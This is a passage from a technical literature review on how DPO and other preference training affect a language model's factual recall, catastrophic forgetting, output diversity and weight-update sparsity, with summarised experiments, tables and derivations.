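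| What training changed | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The weights no longer hold the fact | Retrain briefly on other old questions, then ask again | The answer does not return |
| The model declines more often | Count attempts separately from correct answers | Attempts fall, but accuracy on questions attempted both before and after holds up |
| The answers have a new form | Grade by meaning, or show the model examples of the expected form | The score recovers |
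| The model favours fluent falsehoods | Correct the preference labels and repeat the training | False answers become rarer |

A model that declines the questions it is least certain about will look more accurate on the rest, so a fair comparison uses only the questions that both versions attempted.

Training a model to abstain can greatly lower its measured accuracy. The benchmark *DeclineCraft* (2026) gives models retrieved documents but also accepts answers from memory. It includes two Trust-Align models, which preference training had taught to answer only from the documents and otherwise abstain. Answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The training rewarded these models for withholding what they knew from memory, so the drop is poor evidence that they forgot anything.

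The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching models to refuse unsafe requests before teaching them to refuse questions beyond their knowledge substantially reduced factual correctness. The reverse order preserved factual correctness and still produced both kinds of refusal.

### Can training hide a fact without erasing it?

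Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used a recovery test to check whether facts were still stored. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a new language model on half of them. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

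Zheng and colleagues then took saved versions of the model, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the tested facts should have scored close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final one. Nearly all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to retrieve facts that the model still stored.

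*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces such a loss to particular directions in the update. When new facts have something in common, learning them can push the internal activations for all facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The activations for the old facts remain distinct from one another, but the output layer no longer maps them to the old answers.

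In a test on OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuning on new facts at first slightly raised recall of old facts the model had previously answered correctly, because the model was learning to give answers rather than other continuations. Recall then collapsed. More training on the same new facts restored much of the old recall when those facts concerned invented people with random attributes, but not when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer.

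Palit and colleagues then subtracted the largest rank-one component from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new facts. The edit did not undo a slower loss of individual facts.

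One direction per matrix accounted for much of the damage, which is encouraging evidence for constraining update directions. However, this result comes from a single small model that was learning facts, and DPO updates may not have the same structure.

### Instruction tuning caused more drift than DPO

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, once on legal and once on medical data. Each instruction-tuning set had 60,000 examples, half from the domain, and each DPO set had 126,000 pairs, 40% from the domain. The rest was general data.

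CapTrack uses 28 existing benchmarks and groups the results into what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. It reports changes relative to the starting model, so a fall in accuracy from 50% to 45% counts as −10%. When a multiple-choice response doesn't have the expected form, a language model compares it with the correct answer, which should limit the effect of format changes on the score.

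In the legal experiments, DPO largely preserved scores in the category that includes factual knowledge. Instruction tuning lowered those scores by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models. But most of that loss came from mathematics and coding tests in the same category, so even these larger drops are weak evidence that the models lost facts.

The models' default behaviour changed much more. Instruction tuning reduced the measure of response length by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, while DPO reduced it by at most 6.7%. On prompts with the final question cut off, Gemma's rate of attempting a response fell by 54.9% after instruction tuning, as the model refused more often. Thede and colleagues note that models with large changes in behaviour often kept stable ability scores. DPO still lowered multilingual scores by about 9% in some models, and instruction tuning lowered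 them by up to 29.4%.

In the main experiments, DPO used a learning rate one fifth as high as instruction tuning, which could have explained its smaller effect. Thede and colleagues therefore compared the two methods using the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and effective batch size. Average scores fell by 2.71% with DPO and 12.66% with instruction tuning.

The in-domain results from the main experiments mostly suggest that DPO does not look safe merely because it taught the models less. Across the seven models, the average gain on a legal benchmark was 4.3% after DPO and 2.3% after instruction tuning. On medical advice, a judging model preferred the DPO models' responses to the original models' responses 69% to 89% of the time, compared with 9% to 42% for the instruction-tuned models. However, instruction tuning produced larger gains in all seven models on a test of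 causal claims in biomedical text, so the two methods differed in what they taught the models, not only in how much.

Applying DPO after instruction tuning reversed some of the losses. For Llama on legal data, the drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage of the expected information went from a 14.1% drop to a 4.8% gain. Mathematics scores also partly recovered. This suggests that instruction tuning had made some abilities harder to elicit without erasing them, although Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score can reflect padding or rigid response patterns.

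These results are evidence against a general claim that preference training destroys knowledge. All seven models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the results do not show what a first round of preference training does. RLHF experiments by Lin and colleagues did find losses on older tasks.

Thede and colleagues also tested remedies for forgetting on the models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Replacing the legal data with general data gave mixed results, as did removing the general data from the legal mixture. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones reduced forgetting but also reduced the legal gains. LoRA had the same trade-off, since models trained at lower ranks forgot less but also learned less law. The LoRA tests used instruction tuning, so they do not show how well a low rank protects a model during DPO.

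### When the preferred answer is false

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found that DPO can make false answers more common. They used GPT-4o-mini to label responses in a public preference dataset as factual or not, added responses with deliberately inserted errors, and trained seven models on the resulting pairs. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, and the researchers counted any score below 5 as a hallucination.

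The table gives the share of hallucinated answers. The last two columns show runs with corrected labels and runs that also used a modified loss.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | DPO, corrected labels | Corrected labels and modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.082 |
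| Llama 3 8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | – | 0.300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | – | 0.116 |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in two. Some changes are small. If the test had 500 prompts, as the rounding of the rates suggests, the increase for Qwen2.5-14B is only four answers.

Chaduvula and colleagues blame preference labels that favour fluent, confident responses over true ones. For a question about the capital of Australia, a judge might prefer an elaborate sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". DPO would then make the sentence about Sydney more likely relative to the correct answer. Standard DPO raised average helpfulness scores in all seven models, so it did improve something that judges value.

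Correcting the labels tests this explanation. Chaduvula and colleagues swapped the two responses wherever the preferred one was false and the rejected one true, then repeated the DPO training. They tried this correction on four models whose hallucination rates had risen under standard DPO, and in each model the rate returned to about its starting level or fell below it. The modified loss also subtracts a fixed amount from the DPO log-ratio gap when only the preferred response is factual, so the model must separate the two responses more before the loss becomes small.

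These runs used QLoRA, which trains low-rank adapters on a compressed copy of the model, so low-rank training did not prevent the increase in hallucinations. Better labels helped even with the rank limit in place.

The size of the effect is less certain. Chaduvula and colleagues added synthetic errors and balanced the kinds of pairs before correcting the labels, so their data may contain more misleading labels than an ordinary preference set. The judge also gave a factuality score of 1 to a response that encouraged the user to break an agency's encryption, because it promoted illegal acts, so the hallucination rate includes some unsafe compliance as well as factual error.

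TruthfulQA tests models with fixed-answer questions about common misconceptions. Standard DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at choosing the single correct answer from 50.0% to 47.2%, supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 37.1%, and the full method raised it to 58.5%.

### When the rejected answer is true

A preference pair can also do harm when both responses are correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara used DPO to improve a model's recall of recently learned facts. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic text about 8,819 facts that had changed over time, then built pairs with the reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

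The model already knew many of these facts, so 85.2% of the rejected answers were correct. These correct answers differed from the reference answers only in style, such as length or wording, but standard DPO still trained the model to make them less likely. Accuracy on the new facts fell from 89.2% to 62.0%, while accuracy on the older versions of the same facts fell only from 87.8% to 85.5%.

Style-debiased DPO reverses the preference in pairs where the rejected answer is correct. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets the weight

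$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.148$, the weight is about 0.174. In 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards the style of the reference answers, and 852 push it away with a weight of 0.174 each. The two pushes cancel, leaving a signal from the factual differences. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it requires the style difference to be the same in every pair.

This change raised accuracy to 98.7% on the new facts and 97.6% on the old ones. Standard DPO also did worse than no preference training in two other model families, and the style-debiased version did better. Both methods used the same starting model and reference answers, so the difference must come mainly from how each method used the pairs in training.

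A second experiment tested whether Llama 3 8B could answer questions about long stories from memory. It scored 56.2% before preference training. Standard DPO reached 52.8% at best with its original settings, and tuning them brought the score roughly back to its starting level. Style-debiased DPO reached 59.2% at its best checkpoint. Some of this gain may come from the form of the answers. Style-debiased DPO led the model to write out what it remembered before choosing an answer, whereas standard DPO made its responses shorter.

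Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that preference training mostly changes access to facts, because the KL penalty keeps the ideal solution close to the reference model. In practice, training can move the model further from the reference than that solution. With the higher learning rate, both methods ended about six points below their best scores on the story questions. A recovery test would show whether the models had lost the facts or only access to them.

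### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a contrast from supervised fine-tuning in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B each question under many prompts and kept only the facts it always got right (known) or never got right (unknown). They then trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

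Accuracy on these held-out facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts, held-out accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%, so the forgetting came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning alone. The two larger models they tested followed the same pattern.

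New facts did much more damage when they resembled old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model up to a million invented places, each with a country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes. At a million facts, learning the places with realistic names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, while learning those with codes lowered it by no more than 4, even though the model learned both sets completely. A simple limit on how many facts the model can store would not predict this difference.

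They explain the result with a model of memory in which every subject has an internal representation, or key. Learning a new fact about subject $j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_{a_j}$ are the output directions for answer $y$ and the new answer, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure how closely two directions align. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If "Bergadena" has a key close to Milan's, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan.

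If an update must leave answers about Milan unchanged, it can use only the part of Bergadena's key at right angles to Milan's key. In this simplified model, a null-space constraint would prevent the interference but leave less room to learn new facts about similar subjects.

Kaplan and colleagues tested four weight-based methods that offered little protection: LoRA, weight decay, a penalty on distance from the earlier weights, and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier data. Final held-out accuracy was between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% from ordinary training. A KL penalty towards a lightly trained copy of the model kept accuracy at 91%, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept accuracy at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. The comparison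 did not include gradient projection or a null-space constraint.

Preference training could cause similar forgetting if the preferred responses contain facts the model doesn't know. This seems more likely when people or a stronger model wrote the responses than when the model generated them itself. The model may learn fewer of those facts from DPO than from supervised tuning, because it can lower the DPO loss by making the rejected response less likely. Researchers could test for forgetting by running DPO once on pairs with known facts and once on pairs with unknown facts, keeping the labels correct in both, and then measuring recall of facts in neither set.

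## Does preference training narrow the range of answers?

Preference training often makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. This question arose from a result in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), for which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 and measured how much the summaries differed in wording, meaning and logic (whether they contradicted or implied one another).

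PPO greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but made no clear difference to the logical measure. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues then used the reward model without PPO, to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. This did not make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model's scores can't fully explain why they became more alike under PPO.

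The PPO summaries were less varied than the supervised ones, but GPT-4 judged them better. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work poorly on long answers.

Later work examined how models lose diversity during training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that response entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, fell continuously during RLHF. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based stages differ in how they affect the variety of token predictions and of whole outputs.

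### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of answers after each training stage in 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions, and drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. Their main score is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing.

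The versions belong to three lines, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. The Think line began with supervised training on about 2.3 million step-by-step solutions written by two other models. The Instruct line used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and finally reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained, averaged over the tasks.

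| Line | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

DPO removed 23 percentage points from the Instruct line, more than a third of what was left, but only 4 from the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the Think model had already lost most of its variety, so DPO had little to remove. DPO's effect also varied by task. In the Instruct line, it cut the score on one set of news summaries from 0.282 to 0.083 but raised it on grade-school mathematics from 0.105 to 0.141.

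The first column is easy to misread because Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint, not from the base model. Further supervised training on different data raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of data sources. This is plausible, but no experiment varied the number of sources alone, and the two lines also differed in their preference pairs and in whether the model reasoned before answering.

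RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning does not always destroy variety. But these models also improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model, and a judging model rated their stories about equal to the base model's. Their rewards came from automatic checks on most tasks, so their results are also weak evidence about training on human preferences.

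Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore diversity, and conclude that the loss lies in the weights, not in the format of the output. Their scores support this on most tasks, but not on summaries. When the final Think model summarized Reddit posts, turning off reasoning doubled its diversity score from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, though the summaries became much worse. The same weights could therefore still produce some of the missing variety.

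The choice of measure can reverse the result. On story prompts, the final Think model used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. Its score for variety of wording was 0.80, up from the base model's 0.23, while its score for variety of meaning was 0.20, down from 0.54.

### Why the best policy can be a narrow one

The reinforcement learning objective can favour narrowing even if training works perfectly. For a single prompt, the objective is

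$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is $Z$ times the solution given earlier, $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, so

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

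The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

With $\beta=0.1$, as before, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}=e^2$, or about 7.4. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the best policy gives the better one 88% of the time, even though only 55% of judges prefer it under the Bradley–Terry model. This amplification, known as preference collapse, may also make models overconfident.

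A smaller $\beta$ makes the effect stronger. At $\beta=0.05$, the odds become about 55 to 1. If ten answers start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, the share of the answer with the 0.2 advantage rises from 10% to 45%, and each of the others falls to about 6%.

Under the optimal policy, two answers with exactly equal rewards keep their reference odds, so neither is dropped. In practice, a reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ amplifies its errors along with real differences in quality. Judges may also favour familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that annotators prefer responses that are already likely under the base model, even among equally correct ones. An unusual but good answer would then start with a low probability and also receive a lower reward.

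The formula implies that a larger KL penalty $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. But when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, diversity among summaries of the same post fell further, so their PPO runs evidently did not behave like the ideal solution the formula describes.

### Fewer bad answers, or fewer good ones?

If a base model writes ten different programs and nine crash, losing those nine is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated this useful narrowing from the loss of good answers by recalculating diversity among correct answers only. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model.

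| Task | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost diversity came from programs that failed. However, the base model solved few of these problems, so its diversity among correct answers was measured on a small sample. On IFEval, diversity fell almost as much among correct answers as among all answers, which means the model had stopped giving many responses that followed the instructions.

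Variety among correct answers has a practical use, because people often sample a model several times and take the most common answer. On grade-school mathematics, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the final Think model's by 0.4, mostly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49% on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

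Creative tasks have no answer key, so researchers have to combine a measure of diversity with a judgement of quality. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, using Llama models and variants with different post-training. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. A language model judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

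On this combined measure, models trained with reinforcement learning scored well above supervised ones on both programs and stories. DPO models also scored higher on stories, but their advantage on programs was small enough to be due to chance. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the supervised models. The preference-trained models still scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

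Part of the advantage on programs may come from the score counting a valid program and a broken one as a diverse pair. A model can therefore score higher by producing more valid programs, even if they all do the same thing. If 8 of 32 programs are valid and all 8 do the same thing, the score is 0.39; if 16 are valid and all 16 do the same thing, it is 0.52.

The story score does not have this flaw, but it can also hide a loss of variety. It multiplies the qualities of two stories together, then multiplies the result by the difference between the stories. Two stories of quality 0.5 with a difference of 0.6 score 0.15, while two of quality 0.9 with a difference of only 0.3 score 0.24. The score is sensible for someone who wants several usable stories from a fixed number of samples, but it doesn't show whether training removed good stories that the earlier model could write.

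### Models can also be too varied

A fall in diversity is not harmful if the model was too varied to begin with, so Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people. They used the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. In the example with two answers, preference training raises it from 0.5 to 0.79. The ratio of the model's collision probability to people's is 1 when the two are equally varied, above 1 when the model is too uniform, and below 1 when it is too varied.

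Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. They compared the models' answers with people's using a ratio that is above 1 when the model's answers are more uniform. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers were much more uniform than those of real respondents. For programming problems, the researchers measured similarity of code structure instead of exact matches, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied.

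Supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved the median ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, the ratios for all four models were within 10% of 1 after roughly 3,000 examples, although small amounts of data initially made one model more uniform. The fine-tuning used LoRA, so a low-rank update was enough to increase or decrease diversity.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why this works. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ the model's, and $C$ the collision probability, then

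$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

Training with cross-entropy on enough human responses reduces the divergence on the right side of the bound, which forces the model's diversity towards the human level. DPO's objective compares pairs of responses and does not target this divergence, so the bound doesn't guarantee that diversity will stay near the human level after preference training.

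These experiments show that the base model, the usual point of comparison, doesn't necessarily have the right amount of variety. A constraint that kept a model's diversity unchanged could therefore preserve too much of it. The experiments did not include preference training, so they don't show that it ever makes a model too varied.

### Choosing pairs that reward variety

Preference pairs can be chosen to encourage variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DivPO, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged. DivPO samples many responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and forms a group of high scorers and a group of low scorers. It then uses the most unusual response in the high-scoring group as the preferred response and the most common one in the low-scoring group as the rejected response. Ordinary DPO on the same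 samples would pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

A threshold $\rho$ sets the size of the groups. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the high group contains responses scoring 7 or more and the low group those scoring 3 or less. At $\rho=0$ the method is ordinary DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, the frequency of its words, or a rating from another language model.

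In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. The original model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows results from 10,000 samples per model. "Online" means the model generated new responses for its preference pairs during training.

| Model | Distinct values as a share of valid outputs | Outputs in the right format |
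|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

In online training, DivPO produced far more varied outputs than DPO, with a similar reward-model score. Comparison with the original model is harder because fewer than half of that model's outputs were valid. Ordinary DPO lowered the share of distinct values from 24.1% to 20.4%, but raised the number of usable distinct values from about 1,100 to about 2,000 per attribute. Online DPO reduced both the share and the number.

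In a second test, models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With $\rho=30\%$, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. DivPO also beat the original model on both measures. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model turn the keywords into full stories. Sixteen stories contained 708 distinct words on average with DPO's keywords and 814 with DivPO's, though the reward score was slightly lower with DivPO's. This test shows that varied keywords lead to more varied wording, but not that DivPO taught a model to write stories with different plots.

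Other researchers have changed the reward or the target odds. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a novelty bonus to the reward. On the Reddit summaries that Kirk and colleagues used, the bonus raised diversity by 6% to 18% over ordinary RLHF, depending on the model.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) deal directly with equally good answers in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*. They train agents for tasks such as online shopping, where several courses of action may succeed. Their method still favors successful actions over failed ones, but it sets target odds for each pair of successful actions instead of labeling one better than the other. By default the target is the square root of the reference model's odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. Across three benchmarks, their method had the best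 combination of task success and variety of successful strategies among the post-training methods they compared, including versions of DivPO.

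## Which weights does unconstrained preference training change?

Constraining the update helps only if ordinary preference training would otherwise damage the model's older abilities. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. They found that most weights were unchanged, meaning they had moved by at most 0.00001. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The lowest share in any of the ten models was 68.5%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

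Researchers call an update sparse if it changes few weights. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices rather than concentrated in a few layers. Measured sparsity depends on the cutoff below which a weight counts as unchanged, more for some models than for others. With a cutoff a thousand times smaller, the share of unchanged weights falls only to 76.0% for Tülu 3 8B, but it falls from 80.8% to 52.5% for a model trained with PPO.

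### How an update can be sparse and full rank

The DPO update to Tülu 3 8B was sparse, yet its matrices had on average 99.8% of the highest possible rank. Two small updates, to a layer with three inputs and three outputs, show how this can happen:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0&0\\0&0&0.02\\0&-0.01&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ changes only three of the nine weights but has rank three, because no row is a combination of the others. $B$ changes all nine weights and has rank one. $A$ changes the layer's output for every nonzero input. For the input $(1,-1,0)$, $A$ adds $(0.01, 0, 0.01)$ to the output, while $B$ adds nothing.

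An update that changes few weights can therefore still affect a layer's output for almost every input. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, changing one weight in each row, each in a different column, gives a full-rank update but changes only 0.02% of the weights. An update at 99.8% of full rank leaves only about eight independent input directions completely unaffected. A null-space constraint is meant to leave thousands of directions unaffected, so sparsity can't replace it.

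### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the weights that full DPO training left unchanged matter for learning. They froze those weights and reran DPO from the same starting model, with the same data and settings. The restricted model averaged 41.9% on five tests of reasoning, science and mathematics, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained one. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps, the restricted model scored 72.2% on mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one.

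After DPO, 94% of the weights in the two models had the same values. Much of this agreement follows from the setup, because the frozen weights are ones that full training had also left unchanged. If 81% were frozen, an estimate based on the released Tülu model, about a third of the weights that did train ended up with different values. All the weights matched at a looser cutoff of 0.0001, but the learning rate peaked at 0.0000005, so a weight would need about 200 full-size steps in the same direction to move that far.

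The experiment is good evidence that DPO doesn't need the other weights to reach these scores, but not that freezing them protects anything. A restricted model that nearly reproduces the full one probably reproduces its side effects too. The researchers also had to complete a full training run to learn which weights to freeze. Two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% expected by chance, so an earlier run is only a rough guide to which weights the next will change.

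### The data mattered more than the algorithm

DPO does not always produce a sparse update. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights depended mainly on whether the model was already likely to produce the training responses.

| Training | Responses | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | The model's own, filtered for quality | 91.2% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | Similar to its earlier supervised data | 81.4% |
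| DPO, Zephyr 7B | Unlike the model's own | 7.7% |
| Supervised, Llama 3.1 8B | Unlike the model's own | 6.8% |

If a model already gives a response a high probability, it needs little change to make that response more likely. The KL penalty, by contrast, had almost no effect on sparsity. Reinforcement learning left 69.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The table is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because several of its models come from different projects, so their learning rates may have differed as well as their data.

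In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a better controlled comparison, though they measured forgetting instead of sparsity. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on chemistry questions with four different objectives. Two used responses that the model generated during training (on-policy data), and two used fixed responses from other sources. At the same accuracy on the new task, the on-policy methods preserved more of the model's older abilities. SimPO, one of the two methods that used fixed responses, is a preference loss similar to DPO but without a reference model. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Standard DPO also trains on fixed responses, so preference training does not necessarily preserve a model's older abilities.

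### Changes too small to store

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) show how this low precision makes updates look sparse. They trained five models on math problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 values did not change.

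Rounding removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in these runs was about 0.000003, so the weight would need roughly 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. Training programs often keep a more precise copy of each weight, where these small steps add up. This fits the finding in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) that updates become less sparse as reinforcement learning continues.

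When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Sparsity therefore does not explain why reinforcement learning forgot less in their experiments. The updates had full rank for every algorithm they tried.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding exaggerates sparsity, and found that a higher learning rate largely removed the sparsity. But they argue that rounding alone can't explain which weights change. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data. In one set of attention matrices, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes also tended to avoid the directions in which the original matrices act most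 strongly, whereas supervised fine-tuning targeted them.

Some of this overlap could still come from rounding, because small weights cross the threshold more easily and all five runs started with the same small weights. These runs also used rewards from automatic checks, so it is unclear whether preference data produce the same pattern.

### A theory of sparse DPO updates

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, propose an explanation specific to DPO. They assume that the model's log-probabilities change in proportion to the update, which is roughly true when the update is small. Each preference pair $i$ then pushes the weights in a fixed direction,

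$$\Phi_i=\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ lists how sensitive a log-probability is to each weight at the start of training. After training for a time $T$, the whole update is

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_i A_i\Phi_i,\qquad A_i=\int_0^T\sigma(-m_i)\,dt,$$

where $m_i=\Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta$ measures how strongly the model has learned to prefer the right response in pair $i$.

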